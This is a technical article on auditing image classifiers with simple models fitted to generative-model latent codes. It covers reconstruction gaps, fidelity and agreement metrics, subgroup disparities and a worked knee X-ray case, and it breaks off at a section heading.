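# Auditing image classifiers with simple models fitted to the latent codes of generative models

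## Latent codes, simple models and the classifier under audit

An image classifier assigns a label to an image, such as an arthritis grade to a knee X-ray or a digit to a handwritten numeral. The most accurate classifiers are large neural networks, and even the people who built them can rarely tell from the parameters why an image received its label. One way to audit such a network is to compare it with a much simpler model. The auditor uses a generative model, which is trained to produce images like those in a dataset, to convert each image into a short list of numbers called its latent code. The simple model takes these codes as input. A person then examines the images for which the simple model's output differs from the network's.

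Schutte, Moindrot and colleagues (2021), in *Using StyleGAN for Visual Interpretability of Deep Learning Models on Medical Images*, built most of what such an audit needs. They trained a ResNet50 on 20,123 knee X-rays to predict a severity grade from 0 to 4, and pooled the grades into two groups: no or doubtful osteoarthritis, and mild to severe. They also fitted a logistic regression to predict the same two groups from a code of 512 numbers, and used it to redraw X-rays with more or less disease. A reviewer could instead run both models on a set of X-rays and give a radiologist the ones on which they disagree. The radiologist may find that the network detected a small bone spur that is missing from the code. Or the network's grade may depend on a scanner setting, which would be a shortcut: a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the classifier should not use. Which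 of these a disagreement points to depends on where the codes came from and what the regression learned to predict.

### The black box and the trouble with pixels

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, define a black-box classifier as one whose internals are unknown to the observer or known but unreadable, and they assume that the auditor can query it at will. Here f denotes the classifier and f(x) its answer on image x. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, had less access. They worked with tables of past cases and their risk scores, and could not submit new cases. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, assume more access, including the architecture and the weights, because their method needs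 the classifier's gradients.

A simple model fitted to pixels has a very large number of weights, each tied to a position in the frame. In a study of several kinds of medical scan, *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024) resized chest X-rays to 256 by 256 pixels. A logistic regression on such an image would have 65,536 weights, and if the patient stood slightly to the left, the same weight would apply to a different piece of anatomy. Their latent codes hold 512 numbers per image, 128 times fewer, but that is still a lot to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, remark that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can reasonably comprehend it, even if they can see every weight. The main benefit of using latent codes is probably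 that a generator can turn a change in the code back into a picture for a person to look at.

### Where the codes come from

The variational autoencoder is the oldest of the four kinds of model in common use here. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, start from an account of how images arise: chance picks a code z from a simple distribution, the prior (typically a bell curve in every coordinate), and a second random step produces an image x from z. Two networks then learn together. The encoder takes an image and returns a mean and a variance for each coordinate, so that its output is a small cloud of plausible codes. The decoder, or generator, turns a code back into an image. Training maximises

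$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where q(z|x) is the cloud and p(z) the prior. The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from its code. The second measures how far the cloud lies from the prior and pulls all the clouds towards it, so that a code drawn at random from the prior should decode to something like a real image. An auditor who wants a single code per image can take the mean.

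*Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2015) keeps the encoder and decoder but replaces the second term with adversarial training. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the encoder's codes from codes drawn from the prior, while the encoder learns to produce codes that the discriminator cannot distinguish from those draws. Training alternates between this adversarial step and reducing the reconstruction error. Using handwritten digits and a two-dimensional code, Makhzani and colleagues found that a variational autoencoder left regions of the code space to which no digit mapped, whereas their model filled the space. This matters to an auditor who generates new codes near an existing one, because a code from an empty region may decode to an unrealistic image.

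A generative adversarial network, or GAN, applies the same contest to whole images. The generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, a GAN in which a code passes through several spaces. The code begins as 512 random numbers, z, in a space Z. An eight-layer network maps z to an intermediate code w, also of 512 numbers, in a space W, and further learned transformations turn w into "styles", scaling factors that act at each layer of the generator. Codes in Z must follow a fixed distribution, so if the training set contains no long-haired men, Z has to be warped to leave no room for them, and hair length no longer varies along a straight line. W does not have to follow a fixed distribution, so training can at least partly undo this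 warping, which makes attributes such as hair length easier for a linear model to capture.

The styles can also serve as the code. A StyleGAN2 that generates images of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 9,088 of them. A latent space is disentangled if each coordinate controls one recognisable property of the image. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) measured disentanglement on a scale up to 1, and Z scored 0.31, W 0.54 and the style space 0.75. They also measured how accurately predictors fitted to the codes could recover 31 facial attributes, and got 0.72 for Z, 0.97 for W and 0.99 for the style space. I would not assume that these accuracies carry over to an audit.

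Pretrained classifiers provided the attribute labels, and for each attribute the test used only the 2% of images with the highest classifier output and the 2% with the lowest. It therefore excluded borderline faces, on which a simple model and a classifier are most likely to disagree.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image step by step, so it can turn pure noise into a picture. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021) added an encoder that condenses the image into 512 numbers, the semantic code, which guides the noise removal. Running the process backwards on an image produces a second code, a noise map as large as the image, which holds what the semantic code left out. The decoder can rebuild the image almost exactly from the two codes. When Preechakul and colleagues kept a face's semantic code and drew new noise maps, the overall appearance stayed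 the same and only details of hair, skin, eyes and mouth changed. The simple model in an audit normally receives only the semantic code, so a classifier that relies on fine texture may be using information that went into the noise map. *DiffUE* (2026), a method for altering images so that other models cannot usefully train on them, builds on this design.

### Giving a real image its code

Both kinds of autoencoder and the diffusion autoencoder come with an encoder E. StyleGAN does not, and somebody has to find the code of a real image after the fact, a task known as GAN inversion. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, write it as a search for the code whose generated image lies closest to the original:

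$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \ell\big(G(z), x\big),$$

with G the generator and ℓ a measure of distance between images. Solving this afresh for every image gives good reconstructions and takes a long time. Training an encoder to produce the code in one pass is fast but loses details, sometimes including the identity of a face. A hybrid method starts from the encoder's code and refines it by search.

To train an encoder, Schutte and colleagues sampled codes w, generated the images G(w), and trained a network to recover w from G(w). These pairs are exact, but the encoder is not trained on any real X-rays. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) presents an encoder for editing photographs that trades a little reconstruction accuracy for codes that are easier to edit.

 

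That trade-off can undermine an audit. When Atad and colleagues ran vertebra scans through this encoder and StyleGAN2, the reconstructions looked much like the originals, except that the fracture cavity had mostly disappeared. If a classifier detects fractures by the cavity, no simple model fitted to these codes can match it, and the encoder would be the cause of the resulting disagreements. A simple check is to query the classifier on each image and again on its reconstruction G(E(x)). The reconstruction gap is the share of images on which the classifier's answer changes.

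### Simple models, and what they learn to predict

A logistic regression takes a weighted sum of the code's coordinates, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability, $\sigma(\alpha^\top w + \beta)$. The codes with a probability of one half form a hyperplane, a flat boundary that divides the latent space in two. A linear support vector machine also draws a flat boundary, but places it to leave a wide margin to the nearest codes on either side. Atad and colleagues also use a code's distance from the boundary as a measure of disease severity. A decision tree splits the codes by thresholds on single coordinates, and each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a rule, such as "if coordinate 12 exceeds 0.4 and coordinate 3 does not exceed 1.1, then fracture". A person can relate such a rule to the picture only if its coordinates control something recognisable.

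Any of these models can play either of two roles, and the literature does not always keep them apart. A surrogate g learns the classifier's outputs. The auditor chooses g to minimise

$$\sum_i \ell\big(g(E(x_i)),\, f(x_i)\big),$$

where ℓ now measures the error of a prediction, and hopes that g will describe f. (*Explainable Deep Learning*, a field guide from 2020, files this under "model distillation".) Put the true label $y_i$ in place of $f(x_i)$ and the result is a comparison model, which never receives the classifier's answers and serves as a second opinion on the images. Schutte and colleagues' regression is a surrogate, fitted to the network's labels on generated X-rays. Atad and colleagues' linear models learned from true labels, and there was no separate classifier for them to describe.

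Tan and colleagues trained both a surrogate and a comparison model on tabular data rather than images, and in one case the two relied on different features. The Chicago Police Department had released arrest data with 16 features and a risk score for involvement in a shooting, and had stated that the score used only eight of the features. The surrogate gave weight only to those eight. The comparison model also gave weight to some of the others, because they help predict the outcome. An auditor who fitted only the comparison model and took it for a description of the score would have accused the police of using those other features, contrary to the department's statement and the evidence from the surrogate.

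If a surrogate and the classifier differ on an image, the surrogate has failed to reproduce the classifier there, and the classifier may well be right. When a comparison model differs from the classifier, exactly one of them is wrong, provided there are only two classes and the label is correct. Even then, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a difference between their two models could have several causes, such as sparse data for some groups or features missing from the audit, and that further testing is needed to tell which applies.

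### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate has to match the classifier over a whole set of images. A local one has to match it only near a single image. The local kind goes back to LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. To explain the classifier's answer on one photograph, LIME cuts the photograph into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and queries the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model g that predicts the classifier's output from the list u of patches still present, minimising

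$$\sum_u \pi_x(u)\,\big(f(x_u) - g(u)\big)^2,$$

where $x_u$ is the altered copy and the weight $\pi_x(u)$ shrinks as the copy departs from the original. A cap on the number of patches, ten in their image example, keeps the result readable. The method can expose a shortcut. On a text classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, LIME brought up the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either and which occurred almost exclusively in the atheism class.

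Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a good local match does not imply a good global one, and that patches cannot express every reason. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no list of present and absent patches will explain it. A latent code might, if one of its directions controls the tone. Guidotti and colleagues add that photographs with greyed-out areas are hardly meaningful images, so their own local surrogate, a small decision tree, is trained on images decoded from nearby points in the latent space of an adversarial autoencoder. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that fitting LIME's linear model itself introduces uncertainty. An auditor needs a global model to screen thousands of images, but a local one is better suited to examining an image that the screening has flagged.

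### The procedure from start to finish

1. Train a generative model on images like those the classifier will receive. This step needs no labels.
2. Obtain an encoder, either as part of the generative model or, for StyleGAN, by training one afterwards.
3. Encode and decode a set of real images, query the classifier on originals and reconstructions, and record the reconstruction gap. If it is large, go back to step 1 or 2.
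4. Collect the targets: the classifier's outputs for a surrogate, the true labels for a comparison model. A surrogate can also learn from generated images, as Schutte and colleagues' did, and then it describes the classifier on the generator's images.
5. Fit the simple model to the codes, and keep some images out of the fitting.
6. Run the simple model and the classifier on the images kept out, measure how often they agree, and put a disagreement flag on every image for which their answers differ.
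7. Show each flagged image to a reviewer together with its reconstruction and, for a linear model, a series of versions $G(w + \lambda\alpha)$ that move the code step by step across the boundary.

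## How agreement is measured and what a given rate implies

By the sixth step of the procedure, the auditor has two sets of answers for the same images, one from the classifier and one from the simple model. Fidelity is the usual name for how well the simple model's answers match the classifier's, and researchers calculate it in many ways. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted the metrics into 41 groups, and concluded that the field has no consensus on which to use.

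### Three measures and three kinds of input

Label agreement is the share of images on which the two models give the same label,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[g(E(x_i)) = f(x_i)\big],$$

and the disagreement rate d is one minus that share. Computing it takes nothing from the classifier except labels. If the classifier also returns a score, such as a probability of fracture, the auditor can compute R² on the scores,

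$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(s_f(x_i) - s_g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(s_f(x_i) - \bar{s}_f\big)^2},$$

where $s_f$ and $s_g$ are the two models' scores and $\bar{s}_f$ is the classifier's average score. R² is 1 if the scores are identical, and 0 if the surrogate does no better than repeating the average for every image. The third measure, the AUC (area under the ROC curve), treats the classifier's labels as the truth and the surrogate's scores as the prediction. It is the probability that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random image that the classifier calls positive than to a random image that the classifier calls negative. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, used label agreement, AUC and mean error to audit surrogates for classifiers of tabular data.

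The measures can give very different results. Suppose the classifier labels 10% of the images positive, and the surrogate gives those images a score of 0.7 and all the others 0.6. The AUC is a perfect 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 the surrogate labels every image positive and agrees with the classifier on only 10% of them. Similarly, if the two models give an image scores of 0.49 and 0.51, the difference hardly lowers R², but the image is flagged as a disagreement because the scores fall on different sides of the threshold. An auditor who wants to know how many flags to expect needs to measure label agreement at the threshold the audit will use.

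Measured agreement depends on the inputs as much as on the formula. On real images, the auditor compares f(x) with g(E(x)) and flags disagreements. On reconstructions, the auditor compares f(G(E(x))) with g(E(x)), so both models depend on the same code. On generated images, the auditor draws a code w and compares f(G(w)) with g(w), without an encoder. All three measures work on all three kinds of input, but only real images come with true labels. An original's label may not fit its reconstruction, as with the vertebra scans that lost their fracture cavity. Generated images require only queries, so the sample can be very large. But the sample follows the generator's distribution, so if the generator seldom produces some finding, a surrogate that misjudges that finding will lose almost no fidelity.

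### Accuracy and shared errors

The disagreement rate limits how far apart two models' accuracies can lie. Where the models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so those images add the same amount to each accuracy. Only the flagged images can separate them. Let a be the share of images on which only f is right, and b the share on which only g is right. Then

$$|\mathrm{acc}_f - \mathrm{acc}_g| = |a - b| \le a + b \le d.$$

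If a classifier is right on 92% of a test set and a simple model disagrees with it on 3%, the simple model's accuracy on that test set must be between 89% and 95%. This holds for any number of classes, and for comparison models as well as surrogates. But equal accuracy does not guarantee close agreement, since two models that are each 90% accurate will disagree on 20% of the images if they are never wrong on the same image.

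With two classes the auditor can also work out how many mistakes the models have in common. Adding the two error rates counts every shared mistake twice and every other mistake once. The mistakes that belong to one model alone are exactly the disagreements, so

$$\text{share both get wrong} = \frac{e_f + e_g - d}{2},$$

where $e_f$ and $e_g$ are the error rates. With three or more classes, two models can disagree and both be wrong, and the formula then gives only a minimum.

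In an invented example, a classifier is wrong on 8% of 10,000 labelled images, a simple model is wrong on 14%, and the two disagree on 12%. Both are therefore wrong on (8 + 14 − 12)/2 = 5%, or 500 images, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | g right | g wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| f right | 8,300 | 900 | 9,200 |
| f wrong | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Total | 8,600 | 1,400 | 10,000 |

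The classifier is wrong on 300 of the 1,200 flagged images. Checking the flagged images therefore saves a reviewer time, since one in four is an error, compared with one in twelve or thirteen in a random sample. But an auditor who assumed the classifier was right wherever the models agree would miss the other 500 errors, more than half of the total. The classifier's error rate on the 8,800 images where the models agree is 5.7%, not far below its overall rate of 8%. It would help to have the reviewer also check a random sample of 200 of these images, which should contain about 11 errors.

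### Agreement by chance

An agreement rate of 88% can be worse than what a model would achieve by giving every image the same label. Suppose the classifier and the fitted model each call 10% of the images positive. A model that called every image negative would then agree with the classifier on 90% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_{obs}$ with the agreement $p_{exp}$ that two unrelated models would reach if they gave each label as often as these two do:

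$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}.$$

If two unrelated models each label 10% of the images positive, they agree on a positive label for 1% of the images and a negative label for 81%, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_{exp}$, is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33, compared with 0 for the always-negative model. Of the 1,000 images that the classifier labels positive, the simple model labels only 400 positive.

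Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa by imagining a second classifier that copies the first one's answer with some probability and otherwise answers at random, at its own usual rates. If both classifiers use each label equally often, kappa equals the probability of copying. An auditor would therefore see a kappa of 0.33 if the simple model copied the classifier on a third of the images and guessed on the rest. No logistic regression works this way, and its agreement will usually concentrate on the easy images.

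Kappa cannot reach 1 if the two models use the labels at different rates. If the classifier labels 10% of the images positive and the simple model labels 20% positive, they must disagree on at least 10% of the images. Kappa then cannot exceed 0.62, even if the simple model finds all of the classifier's positives. Klein and colleagues show that the copying interpretation still holds despite such a mismatch if the reference classifier uses its labels equally often. An auditor could arrange this by choosing a test set on which the classifier labels half of the images positive, but the disagreement rate on this set would no longer predict the rate in ordinary use.

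### Why shared errors weaken agreement as evidence

When two models make unrelated errors, an answer they agree on is probably right. If the errors of the two models in the example were independent, both models would be wrong on only 0.08 × 0.14 of the images, or 112 out of 10,000. The flags would then catch 688 of the classifier's 800 errors, and the error rate among agreed images would be 1.4%. With the 500 shared errors in the example, that rate is 5.7%. The reliability of agreement therefore depends on how much the errors overlap, which the auditor cannot measure without true labels.

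A surrogate is poorly suited to finding a classifier's mistakes, because it learns to repeat them. Suppose the auditor improves the simple model in the example until it disagrees with the classifier on only 3% of the images and is wrong on 9%. It now shares 700 of the classifier's 800 errors, so disagreement flags only the other 100. Higher fidelity makes the surrogate describe the classifier more accurately but leaves it less useful for detecting mistakes, and a perfect surrogate would raise no flags. A comparison model is the more natural choice for finding errors.

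A comparison model may nevertheless share many errors with the classifier, especially if both learned from the same images and the same faulty labels. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, devised a measure of this overlap, error consistency. They replace each answer by a note of whether it was right or wrong and compute Cohen's kappa on these notes. The expected agreement then depends on the accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ alone:

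$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2).$$

In the example this is 0.80, and error consistency is 0.39. As with kappa on labels, a mismatch lowers the maximum possible score, here because the two models make different numbers of errors. If the simple model had repeated all 800 of the classifier's errors and added 600 of its own, error consistency would have been 0.70.

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks, all trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, with each other and with people. On 160 line drawings, the highest error consistency between two networks was 0.793, for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and quite different wiring. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the network ResNet-50 scored 0.068 against human observers, while the observers scored 0.331 against each other. This suggests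 that a second neural network is a weaker check on the first than a person is. The images were deliberately odd and the observers saw each one for only a fifth of a second, so the exact values will not apply to a radiologist reading X-rays. Later work still finds a gap, though models and humans agree more than before. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images for newer vision models, reports error consistency between 0.15 and 0.45 for models against humans. Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to older results of this kind and found that the general difference between humans and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between vision models were not statistically significant.

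A simple model fitted to latent codes works differently from a deep classifier, so the two may share fewer errors than two convolutional networks would. But the codes come from an encoder, usually a neural network trained on similar images, which may make the simple model's errors more like the classifier's. Each audit therefore needs to measure the error consistency between the two on labelled images.

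The best recent evidence on shared mistakes concerns language models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two weaknesses in error consistency. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, which matters once there are more than two classes, and it ignores how confident the models were. Their own measure, CAPA, replaces the observed agreement by the probability that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its stated probabilities. For one question with options o this is

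$$\sum_o p_1(o)\, p_2(o),$$

averaged over all questions. The chance level comes from two imaginary independent models that give the correct option the same average probability as the real ones and spread the remainder evenly over the wrong options. The final step is the same as for kappa. With two classes, and with bare labels in place of probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

CAPA measures whether two models' mistakes coincide, not fidelity. By its formula, a classifier that gave the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.8 on every image would score 0 against an exact copy of itself, because the observed and expected agreement are both 0.68. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, which is a concern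 for anyone who checks one model with another.

In one study, nine language models judged other models' free-text answers and gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct on 71% of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67%, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). No one has shown the same effect in latent-code audits of image classifiers, and a logistic regression does not grade answers as these judges do. The statistical problem is still the same, because a checker that fails on the same inputs as the model it checks will report too few of that model's errors.

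Even if two models agreed on every answer, including their errors, they could reach those answers in different ways, such as by relying on different features. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, which produce the same output from any list by different steps. Similar errors are necessary for a common strategy but not sufficient.

### Reconstruction gap and misfit

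A disagreement on a real image can arise in two places. Write $\hat{x} = G(E(x))$ for the reconstruction. Either the classifier's answer changed when the reconstruction replaced the image, so that $f(x) \neq f(\hat{x})$, or the simple model failed to match the classifier on the reconstruction, so that $f(\hat{x}) \neq g(E(x))$. If neither happened, all three answers are the same and there is no flag. The disagreement rate therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two:

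$$d \le r + m,$$

where r is the reconstruction gap and m the rate of misfit between surrogate and classifier on reconstructions.

With two classes the auditor can be exact. If both changes occur on the same image, the second undoes the first, and the surrogate ends up agreeing with the classifier's answer on the original. Those images count once in r and once in m but produce no flag, so

$$d = r + m - 2c,$$

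where c is the share on which both occur. Let the reconstruction gap be 9%, the misfit 6%, and the overlap 2%. The disagreement rate is then 9 + 6 − 4 = 11%. Out of 10,000 images, 700 have a flag because of the reconstruction alone and 400 because of the misfit alone. On a further 200 the models agree by accident. With three or more classes, two changes need not cancel, and only the bound remains.

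The auditor can use this split to decide what to repair. A better logistic regression cannot remove the 700 flags, because the classifier's output changes when it receives the reconstruction, so these flags require a better encoder or generator. A more flexible surrogate or more training data may remove the other 400, since a simple model can fail even when the code contains the information it needs. Determining which group a flag belongs to takes one extra query, f(G(E(x))).

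That query does not show why the classifier's answer changed. The reconstruction may have lost the feature the classifier relies on, or it may only be slightly blurred, which can change some classifiers' answers.

Under this split, a fidelity figure measured on generated images estimates only the misfit on those images and leaves out the reconstruction gap. A surrogate fitted to generated X-rays, like the one Schutte and colleagues trained, could therefore match its network on 94% of them and still disagree with it on far more than 6% of X-rays from real patients.

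### How many images are enough

Suppose the two models agree on all 300 randomly chosen images in a test set. If their true disagreement rate were p, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the result is still compatible with a disagreement rate of 1% at 95% confidence. In a hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year, the models could disagree on about 1,000 of them at that rate. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the disagreement rate after n images without a disagreement is 3/n.

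The uncertainty in a nonzero disagreement rate is easy to underestimate. A rate of 12% has a margin of about plus or minus 0.6 percentage points on 10,000 images and 3.7 points on 300. Reviewing only a sample of the flags adds uncertainty too. If a radiologist checks 100 of the 1,200 flags and finds that 25 are classifier errors, the true share could plausibly be from 17% to 34%. These figures assume that the images are independent. Five X-rays of one knee carry less information than one X-ray from each of five patients, so an auditor with several images per patient should resample whole patients when estimating the margin.

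Kappa is noisier still. Klein and colleagues estimate its interval by bootstrapping. They resample the test set with replacement to its original size, recompute kappa, repeat this many times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. In their simulations, with a true error consistency of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, and it was wider for classifiers that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), which covers text classification, warns that some methods produce intervals that are narrow but inaccurate.

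### Averages and subgroups

The 1,200 flagged images in the example may be spread unevenly across subgroups. If 500 of the 10,000 images came from an older scanner and the models disagreed on 200 of them, the disagreement rate would be 40% for that scanner and 10.5% for the rest, even though the overall rate is 12%. It is also hard to show that the models agree closely on a small subgroup, because 30 images without a disagreement are still consistent with a true disagreement rate of nearly 10%.

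In 2022, Balagopalan and colleagues measured gaps between groups in fidelity, meaning an explanation's agreement with the black box. They used four tabular datasets, covering income, the bar examination, deaths in intensive care, and reoffending. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a neural network as black boxes, and explained both with two local methods, LIME and SHAP, and two global surrogates, a sparse decision tree and a generalized additive model (a sum of separate curves, one per feature). The local methods all had an overall fidelity above 85%. But for the neural network on the bar examination data, LIME's fidelity in the racial group where it was lowest was 21.4 percentage points below its average. The largest shortfall for a global surrogate was 13.5 points, with the same network and data. Elsewhere the gaps were often small, and on the reoffending data none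 of these shortfalls exceeded one point. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest.

They also proved a result that matters to anyone who uses a surrogate to judge fairness. Take the difference between two groups in the average output, which for labels is the difference in the rate of positive answers. The surrogate's difference departs from the black box's by exactly the difference in the surrogate's mean error between the groups:

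$$(\bar{g}_1 - \bar{g}_0) - (\bar{f}_1 - \bar{f}_0) = \overline{(g - f)}_1 - \overline{(g - f)}_0.$$

A surrogate can agree with a classifier equally often in two groups and still hide the classifier's unequal treatment of them, if its errors go in opposite directions. For example, suppose a classifier labels 20% of one group positive and 10% of the other. The surrogate changes 5% of the first group's images from positive to negative and 5% of the second group's from negative to positive. It then agrees with the classifier on 95% of the images in each group, but labels 15% of both groups positive.

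Retraining LIME's linear model with more weight on the examples it got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Retraining the decision trees on data with balanced groups brought no consistent improvement.

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) looked for causes of such disparities in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*. They simulated data for two groups and explained the resulting classifiers with LIME. In separate experiments, they removed part of the disadvantaged group's range from the training data, made the relation between a feature and the outcome differ between the groups, and withheld a relevant feature from the black box. Each change widened the gap in explanation quality, more so for neural networks than for linear models. The second and third effects also appeared in real income data. *Gender Bias in Explainability*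 (2025) reports gender disparities in the faithfulness, robustness and complexity of explanations for text classifiers. None of these experiments used images or latent codes. An encoder is another possible source of a gap because it may reconstruct common kinds of image better than rare ones, so the auditor should compute the reconstruction gap and the misfit separately for each group.

Matching a classifier's differences between groups can also take many more queries than matching its average behaviour. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues studied this in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), but only for text classifiers. They built a hate-speech classifier that ranked comments about some groups less accurately than comments about others, and fitted a surrogate to its scores. The surrogate was a language model, BERT, with about 1.2 million adjustable parameters. Its scores correlated well with the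 classifier's after a few hundred queries, but it took roughly 500 to 750 to reproduce the size of the gap between groups. Before that, it often got the direction of the gap right but the size badly wrong.

The much lower figure of 144 queries in the same paper comes from a different method, which compares pairs of surrogates instead of relying on one to imitate the classifier. In each round, Hartmann and colleagues take all the surrogates that fit the scores collected so far, find the one with the largest group gap and the one with the smallest, and query the texts on which these two differ most. The true gap should lie between the two extremes, and the interval shrinks with every round. On the hate-speech data, this method needed 144 queries on average to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while stratified random sampling needed 5,956. A logistic regression on 512 coordinates has far fewer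 parameters than their BERT surrogate, so its group gap may settle after fewer queries. An auditor can check this by plotting the surrogate's group gap against the number of queries and continuing until the curve is flat.

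## Knee X-rays and lymph node slides: a logistic regression on StyleGAN codes

Schutte and colleagues used the simplest version of the method, fitting logistic regressions to StyleGAN codes for two networks, the one that grades knee X-rays and another that detects cancer in lymph node tissue. The paper reports test scores for both networks and their regressions. These scores don't establish how closely the regressions match the networks, though they look reassuring.

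### From a sampled code to an edited X-ray

Schutte and colleagues use each generated image G(w) twice. Paired with its code w, it helps to train the encoder E, here a ResNet50. The classifier f also labels it, and the regression learns to predict that label from w. To explain the classifier's answer on a real X-ray x, they encode the X-ray, move its code along the regression's weight vector α, and generate a new image:

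$$x_\lambda = G\big(E(x) + \lambda\alpha\big).$$

A positive λ increases the predicted severity and a negative λ reduces it, so a series of values gives a sequence of X-rays from healthier to more diseased.

The choice of α follows from the form of the regression. Its log-odds for a code w are $\alpha^\top w + \beta$, and adding λα raises them by $\lambda\|\alpha\|^2$. No other step of the same length raises them further, so α is the shortest way to the boundary, which the code reaches at

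$$\lambda^* = -\frac{\alpha^\top E(x) + \beta}{\|\alpha\|^2}.$$

"Shortest" refers to distance in the latent space, so a short step can still change the image a great deal or change several properties at once. The regression's prediction changes at λ*, but the classifier's may change earlier, later or not at all, and checking this requires running the classifier on each edited image. Schutte and colleagues do not report how often the classifier's prediction changed. Their sequence starts, at λ = 0, with a reconstruction of the patient's X-ray rather than the X-ray itself.

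### What the four AUCs allow

The knee X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that X-rayed the same patients repeatedly over several years. With the grades pooled into two groups, the network reached a test AUC of 89% and the regression 80%. For the second experiment, Schutte and colleagues used 224,166 small patches from slides of breast cancer patients' lymph nodes, each labelled by whether it contained tumour cells. On these patches, the network reached 92% and the regression 95%.

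The paper does not state whether the regressions' AUCs were calculated against the true labels, as the networks' were, or against the networks' outputs, which the regressions were trained to predict. Only AUCs calculated against the networks' outputs would measure the regressions' fidelity to the networks.

Suppose first that both AUCs use the true labels and the same X-rays. Ignoring ties, the network then puts 11% of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy knee in the wrong order, and the regression 20%. The two models order 9% of the pairs differently if the regression repeats all of the network's mistakes, and 31% if they share none. For the lymph node patches, the same calculation gives a range from 3% to 13%.

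These limits apply to the order of pairs, whereas a disagreement flag depends on the labels of single images. In an invented example, 60% of diseased knees have both a narrowed joint space and bone spurs, 20% have only the narrowing, and 20% have only the spurs, while healthy knees have neither. A classifier scores every knee with narrowing 1 and the rest 0, and a simple model does the same with spurs. Each has an AUC of 90%, since a tied pair counts as half, but they respond to different signs and give different labels to 40% of the diseased knees.

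If the regression's AUC is instead measured against the network's answers, 80% is a rather loose fit. For a pair of knees that the network classifies as one diseased and one healthy, the regression would rank them in the wrong order one time in five. It would then be pointless to compare the 80% with the network's 89%, because the two would measure different things.

The histology result is easier to misread, because the regression's higher score (95% against the network's 92%) doesn't show that it captured everything the network learned. If both scores use the true labels, the two models must order at least 3% of the pairs differently. A surrogate can outperform the network it was trained on. If the network's mistakes are scattered irregularly, a flat boundary can't follow them, and fitting it to thousands of the network's answers averages out some of the mistakes. The regression would then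 detect tumours better than the network because it copied the network imperfectly.

A regression fitted to the true labels might also reach 95% without querying the network. An auditor could therefore fit both a surrogate and this comparison model to the same codes and count how often each agrees with the network on real patches. If the surrogate agrees no more often than the comparison model, it has probably learned what tumours look like and little that is specific to the network.

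The score may be lower on the knees because the codes lack information, because the encoder assigns poor codes to real X-rays, or because a flat boundary is too simple. Han, Kather and colleagues (2021), in *Image prediction of disease progression by style-based manifold extrapolation*, provide some evidence about the codes. They also trained a StyleGAN on knees from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, but found the code of each X-ray by search instead of with a trained encoder. A small neural network with one hidden layer then predicted severe knee pain from the 512 numbers with an AUC of 0.69, about as well as published algorithms that use the whole image. It also recovered the severity grade. So the codes can hold a good deal of diagnostic information, although pain is hard to predict from any X-ray and an AUC of 0.69 is not difficult to match.

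### Patches that the generator cannot rebuild

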